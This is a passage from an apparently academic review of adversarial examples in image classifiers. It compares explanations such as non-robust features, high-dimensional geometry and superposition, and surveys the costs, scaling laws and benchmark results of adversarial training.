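None of these proofs shows what attackers exploit in a network trained on ordinary photographs, so other researchers have run experiments to find the cause of the vulnerability. A defence that adds a component but leaves the cause in place can at best make it harder to exploit. The main proposed causes are fragile patterns in the data, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and the way networks pack information into a limited number of dimensions.

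### Predictive features that are easily altered

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers are vulnerable because they have learned something true about the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y · f(x)] is above zero. It is robust if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

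E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task. Training for accuracy alone does not favour ears and tails over an invisible pattern that predicts the class equally well.

To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly robust features:

1. They trained a robust network by adversarial training.
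2. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random as a starting point.
3. They adjusted the pixels of the starting image until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to x.
4. They gave the result x's label.

Because the starting image is random, any feature that the robust network ignores should carry no information about the label. A new network was then trained on these images in the ordinary way and tested on the real test set. The budgets in the table are straight-line distances.

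| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the training images alone raised robust accuracy from 4% to 48% at the smaller budget, without a larger network or adversarial examples in the new network's training. The control in the last row rules out the rebuilding procedure itself as the cause. The gain also seems real, since robust accuracy in a variant that started from random noise levelled off at 48.27% as the attack grew to 2,500 steps of PGD. But the new network was still much less robust than the one its data came from.

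In the second experiment, the researchers chose a target class for each image and made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the image to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class, so a person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". When the target classes were random, a new network trained on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on the real, correctly labelled test set, compared with 10% for guessing.

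In a stricter version, the target was always the next class in the list. Every visible cue in training was therefore associated with the wrong class, and a network that relied on those cues would misclassify nearly every test image. The new network still classified 43.7% of test images correctly. When a robust network generated the perturbations instead, accuracy fell to 5.8%, and the new network gave the next class for 65.5% of test images. The adversarial changes to ordinary networks' inputs therefore contain information about the target class that a new network can learn and use.

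### Objections to the feature experiments

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced several replies published in the journal *Distill*. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations contained faint traces of the target class's robust features. He found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in the random-target version. This finding weakens the random-target result, but the traces are a less likely explanation of the next-class result, where the visible features of the original image are much stronger and point to the wrong class.

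Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, devised a way to make adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier rather than patterns in the data. These examples do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to keep a model vulnerable unless training discourages it from using them. A defence that removed every useful non-robust feature could therefore still leave some adversarial examples.

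Ilyas and colleagues' definition of useful, non-robust features is also broader than the idea behind it. They acknowledge, citing *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), that a robust feature added to a useless but easily altered one would count as useful and non-robust, even though an attacker would be changing only the useless part. They reply that a network could not have learned to classify real images from perturbations of this kind.

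*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later questioned how general non-robust features are. Li and colleagues found that these features were of little use in methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden patches, while robust features remained useful. They conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one way of training. Networks trained without labels on robust features also largely failed under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's four-attack test, so removing non-robust features from the data is not a dependable way to remove the vulnerability.

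### Errors on two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task with no fragile features of this kind. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere the point is on. A rule that measures the point's distance from the centre makes no errors.

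"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. The paper then attacked it with a version of PGD that could move a point only along its own sphere, so every altered point still belonged to its original class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

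Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness follows from the error rate. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies below. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any equator one might draw. In 500 dimensions, the typical height above or below the equator is only 1/√500, or about 0.045. The errors are furthest from other points on average when they form a single cap around a pole. But a cap that contains 1% of the surface begins 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of about 0.10, which is a short step from almost everywhere.

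If the error rate falls from 1% to one in a million, the edge of the cap moves to 4.75 standard deviations, or about 0.21. Reducing errors ten-thousandfold therefore only doubles the distance an attacker must cover.

The bound holds for any model. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest possible for that rate. This relationship was much the same for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters as for a far simpler network with one hidden layer. On this task, extra parameters can increase robustness only by reducing errors.

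Eliminating the last errors took more data and more units than reaching high accuracy. The simpler network squares the outputs of its hidden units, so its boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each dimension. It makes no errors only if all 500 coefficients are between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all of them were in this range. After training on one million, well over half were outside it, although the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. On a typical point, the coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point along the axes where the coefficients are wrong.

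In 2,000 dimensions, a network with half the units needed for a perfect boundary still had estimated error rates of only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer. A network can therefore seem more than large enough from its accuracy but be too small to remove the vulnerability. This is broadly in line with the law of robustness.

### Real images do not fill a sphere

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* extended the geometric argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The 2018 paper proved that if a class takes up enough of a sphere, nearly every point in it lies close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. Real classes may occupy much less space than this, or be stretched along a few directions in which an attacker would have to change an image a lot.

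Gilmer and colleagues raised this objection to their own account and tested it on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry therefore doesn't prevent a network with a similar error rate from being far more robust than ordinary training makes it.

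An adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues achieved much of it, with an estimated distance of 5.0 and an error rate of 1.4%. It made twice as many errors as the ordinary network, yet its errors were almost four times as far away. The true distance may be somewhat smaller, since a better attack could find closer errors, but the sphere result would require the network with more errors to have closer ones.

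The sphere result is best read as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classification is impossible. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on the theory of deep learning, presents it this way. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructed a nearly perfect robust classifier for the concentric spheres themselves, although standard networks are extremely hard to train robustly on that task in high dimensions.

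### Interference between features in superposition

Many researchers think a network represents a concept, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A space of 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If a network stores 100 concepts there, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one concept partly activates others. Storing concepts this way is called superposition, and the unwanted activation is called interference. Superposition works because natural inputs contain only a few of the concepts at a time.

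Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of 50 others. If a natural image fully activates two of them, they add 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the target's reading, which the network can learn to ignore by setting a threshold. An attacker who activates all 50 by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0, as if the target were fully present. Small changes add up as in the earlier weighted sum, but across stored features instead of pixels.

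*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) measured adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. The paper leaves open how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used similar networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. The networks stored more features and became more vulnerable when the features were made rarer, and they stored fewer after adversarial training. But vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. The arrangement of the features must therefore matter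 as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into many rarely active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, though adversarial training could also make activations easier to reconstruct for other reasons. PGD attacks increased the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as the superposition account predicts. The single-step attack increased it only to 128, which fits less well unless that attack seldom succeeded.

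Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this more precisely in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They gave a small network scattered evidence for several classes and trained it to pick the class with the largest total. Because the right answer can be found by adding up the evidence, they could check whether an attack had changed it. When the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, perturbations predicted from the overlaps between class directions closely matched the actual ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0). When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, so extra width removed the vulnerability in this task.

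Image classifiers gave a different result. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and inserted a layer of adjustable width just before the output. From the overlaps between class directions, they predicted how an attack that turns a truck into a car would disturb the scores of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. Their predictions correlated with the actual disturbance at 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but at only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded at the full width of ten, but overlap in the final layer explained little of their form. This counts against the idea that widening the last layer would be enough to remove the vulnerability. It does not refute the superposition account as a whole, because features in earlier layers may still have interfered. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient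 for vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary.

### Attacks that transfer between models

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another trained separately. Random flaws in individual networks would not produce this transfer, so it is evidence of a shared cause.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to fragile features that different networks learn from the same kind of data. They trained five network designs on the next-class dataset, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from these images, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks of that design. Nakkiran's adversarial examples fit this pattern, since they did not transfer and networks could not learn from them.

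Stevinson and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to shared overlaps between features. They varied how strongly the inputs to small networks correlated with one another. With independent inputs, networks arranged their features differently from one training run to the next, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs for paired classes occurred together, 33% transferred. When inputs were correlated across all the classes, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred.

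Both accounts treat the data as the common source, so the transfer of attacks between models does not show which is right. But the geometric account is incomplete, because the sphere theorem shows that each model's errors lie close to most points without explaining why two models should make the same errors.

### What each explanation predicts for larger and more complex systems

The explanations have different consequences for defences. Most entries below are inferences from the proposed mechanisms, because these experiments seldom tested defences directly.

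| Explanation | Wider network | Added purifier | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile features in the data | Little help under ordinary training, because the features still improve accuracy | Helps if it erases fragile features, at some cost in clean accuracy | Little help if the members learn the same features |
| High-dimensional geometry | Helps only by reducing errors | Helps only if the combined system makes fewer errors | Helps only if the combined system makes fewer errors |
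| Superposition | Helps if features overlap less, but not if the network stores more of them | May help by removing unnatural combinations of features | Helps if the members arrange features differently |

The geometric entries have the strongest support, at least for the spheres. The theorem applies both to ensembles and to a purifier followed by a classifier, because each is itself a classifier.

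A network may not use all the dimensions it has, which further complicates the superposition entry for wider networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, and gradually strengthened weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The layer's nominal width stayed the same, but the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

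The feature and superposition accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, fragility is a property of a pattern in the data for a given perturbation budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. The main experiments do not settle this. Training on images with only robust features would also leave a network with less to store, and therefore less interference. Gorton and Lewis similarly suggest that the perturbations in the mislabelled images activate interfering combinations of useful features. A decisive test would vary superposition throughout a real network while holding the data fixed, but Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this.

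In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to combine the two accounts using a toy network with 30 strong features, representing robust ones, and 70 weak features, representing non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. With ordinary training, it kept all 100 features at two of those levels. This supports the explanation that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves the network with fewer features to store.

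However, the design made this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack's budget was a tenth of the average size of the whole input, or roughly 1. A weak feature never exceeded 0.2, so the attacker could typically erase every active weak feature at once. The network also reconstructed its inputs rather than classifying them. The experiment shows that the accounts can be compatible, but not that real networks work this way.

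These results are also compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning needs more data. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, a network that must ignore fragile features gets less usable information from each image, so it needs more images to learn the same task.

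## Adversarial training experiments: what larger models gain and what they cost

Adversarial training has held up well under stronger attacks, but it seems to need large networks. Mądry and colleagues trained networks of increasing size this way in 2017. Their smallest networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same answer. Wider networks learned the task and were more robust, on both digits and CIFAR-10. Their explanation was that keeping a whole box of points around each image on the correct side takes a more complicated boundary than separating only the images, and that a small network cannot represent such a boundary.

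Researchers have since made both the networks and their training sets much larger, at a high cost in training compute and clean accuracy.

### Twenty-seven passes instead of three

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the forward passes used by a leading CIFAR-10 recipe. A forward pass is the computation a network needs to classify an image once.

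In ordinary training, each step runs the network forward once and then backward to find out how to change its weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it computes gradients for the weights as well as for the signals between layers, so a step takes about as much compute as three forward passes. An attack needs no weight gradients, so each of its backward passes takes only as much compute as one forward pass.

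| Part of an adversarial training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Run on the unaltered image, as a reference for the attack | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps, each with a forward and a backward pass | 20 |
| Runs on the unaltered and the altered image to compute the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both images to update the weights | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The last two rows cover two images because the recipe's loss function, called TRADES, penalises both errors on the unaltered image and any difference between the outputs for the altered and unaltered images. The total is 27 passes, nine times the 3 needed for ordinary training. By the same count, the seven-step method of Mądry and colleagues takes 7 × 2 + 3 = 17 passes, or 5.7 times as many as ordinary training. The extra computation is needed only during training, so the trained network runs as fast as an ordinary network of the same design.

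### Cheaper attacks during training

A single-step attack would reduce the computation to 5 passes, or 1.7 times that of ordinary training. This can work surprisingly well at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. In late 2020, the public leaderboard RobustBench, which scores defended classifiers with AutoAttack, listed a single-step method on a small ResNet-18 at 43.21% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues.

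Free adversarial training (FreeAT) gets the gradients for the attack and for the weights from the same backward pass and reuses each batch of images several times. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared it with ten-step training on a small CIFAR-10 network, again using AutoAttack.

| Budget | FreeAT | Ten-step training |
|---|---|---|
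| 8/255 | 40.23% | 46.95% |
| 12/255 | 28.04% | 33.30% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 22.29% |
| 32/255 | 0.00% | 11.48% |

FreeAT loses about seven points at the usual budget and fails completely at twice that budget. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the weak attack used in training, usually by distorting the loss around each image so that one large step no longer leads to an error, although several smaller steps still do. The result is unintended gradient masking, and a developer who tested only with the training attack would see excellent results.

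Adding random noise before the single step delays the failure. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, one such method reached 10.30% at 16/255, close to the 10.93% of ten-step training, but dropped to 0.00% at 32/255. Adding a penalty term raised this to 3.46%, compared with 4.13% for ten-step training. These variants can therefore save most of the extra compute at small perturbation budgets, but only testing with a stronger attack can show whether they have worked.

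The ten-step results also fall steeply. At 32/255, robust accuracy is 11.48%, barely better than the 10% a network would get by giving the same answer to every image.

### A scaling law with a term for data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on network size and on the quantity and quality of the training data. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a standard image classifier, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. Their 238 training runs used more than 10²² FLOPs in total. Because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, they used generative models to produce up to 100 million more, and the networks saw nearly all of these only once.

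They measured data quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. An FID of 0 means that the two sets match, and their seven sets of generated images ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. Their main formula for the loss L is

L = A/Nᵅ + B′/Dᵝ + E′

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, while E′ is a floor that neither can lower. Data quality enters through B′ and E′:

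B′ = B · (1 + FID)ᵛ and E′ = E · (1 + FID)ᵘ

The remaining letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the runs. The loss combines errors on unaltered and attacked images. For one of the better generators, with an FID of 1.76, the fitted floor is 0.56. For hypothetical perfect images it is 0.48, which implies that u is about 0.15. Better images therefore lower both the floor and the amount of training needed to approach it.

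The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of training compute between network size and dataset size. With good data, the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.48 and the best dataset size as compute to the power 0.52, so with ten times the compute, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large. With the worst images, a different fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the extra compute should go into a larger network.

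By this rule, the previous record model was too large. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute on more data, reached 71.59%. Bartoldson and colleagues then used more compute to train a WideResNet-94-16 (depth 94, width 16) on 500 million images, some of them repeated. It reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Judging by the shallower networks of the same width, it has roughly 365 million parameters.

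Older leaderboard results also show how much training data contributes. In the 2020 edition of RobustBench, WideResNet-70-16 had a robust accuracy of 57.14% without extra training data and 65.87% with it. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% to 91.10%. We would expect this from Schmidt and colleagues' theory. A larger network helps, but much of the improvement attributed to size depends on having enough training data.

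### The predicted plateau near 90%

The formula, converted from loss to accuracy, predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect training images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs available in 2024. Their record model took a little over 10²¹ FLOPs, so gaining the remaining 16 or 17 points would take about a billion times as much compute.

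The estimate is a long extrapolation, because the largest run used to fit the formula took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and the predicted requirement is about four billion times that. Whether the loss plateaus at all also depends partly on the choice of formula. One of the paper's three methods fits a simple power law with no floor. For images with an FID of 1.76 and 10²⁵ FLOPs, it predicts a loss of 0.50, which is below the main formula's limit of 0.56 for those images. The third method, which treats data quality in a more complicated way, gives a floor of 0.55.

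The three methods agree on more practical matters, including that the previous record model was too large for its training budget. Networks trained according to their recommendations broke the record, which is good evidence for the formula over a modest range but much weaker evidence about 10³⁰ FLOPs. All the runs used one family of networks and one dataset, and a better training algorithm could change the constants. The firmer conclusion is that current methods gain robustness very slowly as compute increases.

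### Attacked images that people also misread

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer showed what their labels said, which could explain a plateau below a perfect score. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of those images and rated their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

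The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 about 44%. If people would have correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. Some had become ambiguous. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else.

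An adversarial example must leave the correct answer unchanged, so these 727 images are not adversarial examples, and a classifier that changes its answer on them is not necessarily making a mistake. "Unsolved" therefore overstates the remaining work at this budget. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The gap between them is still 17 points, and people can recognise the other 1,902 images that the network misclassifies.

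Yang and colleagues' proof that a perfect classifier exists for CIFAR-10 is consistent with this result. Their classifier keeps the original label for every point within the budget, including points where people now see a different object. The original label is correct only if the attack has left the object recognisable.

The study used only three raters, all from the team that proposed the explanation, so they had a stake in the result. They also mislabelled some of the unaltered images, so the attack did not cause all of the 10% error. The result covers only attacks on this network. Attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that look meaningful to people, whereas the changes made by attacks on ordinary networks usually look like faint noise. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that this creates a new risk, since someone could use a robust network to design images that mislead people.

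### The best robust models

The 73.71% record still stood on the latest available version of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so these results show the best published there rather than the best possible with current hardware. The budget is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Model | Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
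|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | about 365 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same with MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | about 365 million | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 267 million | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same with MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 267 million | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | ImageNet | about 197 million | 78.80% | 62.12% | – |

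MeanSparse, a component added to a network after training, suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their averages. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points. But when attackers replaced the component with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, lower than without MeanSparse, according to RobustBench. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench records an apparent gain of 2.1 points that became a loss of 0.4. The component had obstructed the standard attack without making the network more robust.

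The ImageNet model uses the same component, and Bunzel gives only its AutoAttack result, so the 62.12% may be a point or two too high. The ImageNet result is also hard to compare with the CIFAR results because it uses a smaller budget.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually compare new models with earlier robust ones, so they don't show how much clean accuracy the new models give up. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points. "Similar design" includes approximate matches for networks whose exact ordinary accuracy nobody has published.

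| Test | Robust models | Their mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar design | Gap to exactly the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

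The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model matters to someone choosing a system, because they could deploy the ordinary model instead. Comparing the robust model with an ordinarily trained model of the same design better isolates the effect of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model is 99.5% accurate, so it misclassifies about 5 of every 1,000 unaltered images, while the record robust model misclassifies about 63.

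These gaps are approximate. Bunzel took the accuracies of ordinary models from published papers and model collections, which used different training recipes. For WideResNet-28-10, his reference is 96.0%, while RobustBench lists an ordinary model at 94.78%, so the choice of reference changes the apparent loss of accuracy by more than a percentage point. More than a quarter of the robust models in the main CIFAR-10 test also had extra training data, which can hide some of the loss.

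Newer robust models lose less clean accuracy. Their average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.0% for models published in 2019 to 91.4% for those from 2024, and on ImageNet from 62.6% to 77.4%. MixedNUTS comes closest to the best ordinary model in the main CIFAR-10 test, trailing it by 4.3 points. It preserves clean accuracy by combining a robust and a non-robust classifier, which adds inference compute. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary model by an average of 21 points. These measurements don't show whether such losses are unavoidable, as in Tsipras and colleagues' constructed task, or come from training methods that could improve.

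### Attacks outside the training budget

A network trained against one kind of change may remain vulnerable to others. For example, the two common CIFAR-10 budgets each allow changes that the other doesn't. The usual one lets an attacker change all 3,072 values in an image by up to 0.031 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images to 0.5. Under the second budget, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the first budget's limit. Changing every value by 0.031, as the first budget allows, moves the image a straight-line distance of √3,072 × 0.031, or about 1.7, which exceeds the second budget's limit.

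*Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across such distance measures for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. This figure is only a rough guide because the paper's table of models gives the same reference for two different papers. But a gap of this size would cancel much of the progress since 2018, when the best robust accuracy was about 44%.

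Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether training on visible image changes carries over to new ones. They laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over half the images in ImageNet's training set and retrained a ResNet50 on the result. The network was then robust to patterns of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not to colours missing from its training, so its robustness did not extend to such patterns in general.

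Six people identified more than 93% of similar patterned images even at the heaviest setting. At that setting, the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised. The retrained ResNet50 came close to human accuracy on patterns like those it was trained on, while the original struggled even with the faintest ones.

### Model size without adversarial training

Zimmerli and colleagues also measured what size contributes in models that never had adversarial training. They tested 36 image models with about 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their attack success rate counted only images that a model had classified correctly before the alteration. For a model with N parameters, the average rate followed

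141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(N)

The formula gives 42% for a model with 25.6 million parameters, and each tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by 13.4 points. It must fail for very large models, because it gives a rate of zero at 35 billion parameters and a negative rate beyond that. In a similar formula for the amount of training data, each tenfold increase lowers the rate by only 3.2 points. Larger models usually have more training data, and when the researchers separated the two effects, size accounted for 12.5 points and data for 0.5.

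The attacks were random changes of colour and contrast, overlaid patterns, added objects, common kinds of image damage such as blur, and artistic versions of the same objects. The attacker had no access to the model, and none of the attacks was adaptive, meaning that none searched for the weaknesses of a particular network. The study therefore measures how well a model tolerates unusual images, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether the same trend would hold for gradient-based attacks.

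There is good reason to doubt that it would. The ordinary WideResNet in RobustBench's 2020 edition was accurate on clean images, but its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.00%. As the sphere experiments found, a model can tolerate every change that an attacker picks blindly and still have an error very close to each image.

Size is also a less reliable guide than the formula suggests. SwinV2-L, with 198 million parameters, had an attack success rate of 16.8%, while the formula predicts about 30%. That difference is as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in size. DINOv2-G, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest rate, at 10.3%. Models trained on roughly 155 times as many web images came close to that rate but did not match it.

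### Training time and survival time

A larger model takes longer to attack as well as longer to train, because every step of an attack involves running the model. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, asked which of the two grows faster. They borrowed survival analysis, which doctors and engineers use to predict the time until a death or a breakdown, and applied it to the time until an attack succeeds. Their measure is the ratio

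training time per training image / expected time until a successful attack

They consider a model broken if the ratio is well above 1, since finding an error is then cheaper than training.

The experiments covered ResNets of five depths, from 18 to 152 layers, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks were combined with four simple defences: adding noise to the training images, adding noise to the outputs, rejecting uncertain answers and reducing the precision of the input. Deeper networks survived slightly longer, but in the fitted model slower inference accounted for most of this gain and depth itself for little. Training time grew much more than survival time, so the smallest network tended to have the best ratio of survival time to training time. Every configuration did badly against both the fast gradient method and PGD.

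The argument depends on Meyers and colleagues' assumptions that attackers and developers use similar hardware and that cost is proportional to time. They leave out adversarial training because it takes too long to run in an experiment of this size, but argue that even a defence that worked 99% of the time would improve the ratio by only about two orders of magnitude. Their results therefore show that depth adds little to the robustness of ordinarily trained ResNets, but provide no direct evidence about the networks at the top of RobustBench.

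Dividing training time by the number of images greatly affects the test's result, as the record CIFAR-10 model shows. Training used each of its 300 million synthetic images about 1.7 times, at 27 passes each time, or about 45 passes per image. A twenty-step PGD attack takes 40 passes. If it succeeded as often as AutoAttack, on 26% of images, an attacker would need about 150 passes per success. The ratio of training passes per image to attack passes per success would be about 0.3, so the model would pass the test even though a quarter of its inputs are open to attack. Comparing the entire training run with one successful attack gives a ratio of about 90 million.

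A comparison of total compute does favour the attacker as models grow. If developers follow the scaling rule of Bartoldson and colleagues, they use ten times as much training compute to train a network about three times as large, so each step of an attack takes only about three times as much compute. Raising training compute from 10²¹ to 10³⁰ FLOPs, a billionfold increase, would raise the compute for each attack step about 20,000-fold.

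Attackers, however, compare the cost of an attack with what they expect to gain from it, not with what the developer spent on training. A defence can therefore be worth buying even if it costs more than the attack that breaks it. The comparison with training costs is more useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for another round of training.

### What adversarial training protects

The record model misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images before any attack. AutoAttack at 8/255 causes it to misclassify another 1,997, leaving 7,371 correct. An ordinary network typically classifies none correctly under the same attack.

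Nobody has proved that the 7,371 images are safe. A better attack may find errors near some of them, and past corrections suggest how many. Croce and Hein's stronger test lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by three points, and the adapted attack on MeanSparse lowered that defence's robust accuracy by about two. A similar correction here would leave robust accuracy at around 70%, so most of the gain is a real reduction in vulnerability within this threat model.

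The 1,902 images that people can still recognise remain vulnerable, and enlarging the same kind of model would reduce that number only slowly. Attacks that use a different distance measure, a larger budget or unfamiliar colours can also succeed where the tested ones failed. Extra training compute gives much less protection against these attacks, and attackers need more compute mainly because they have to run a larger network.

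## Attempts to break defences that add components or randomness

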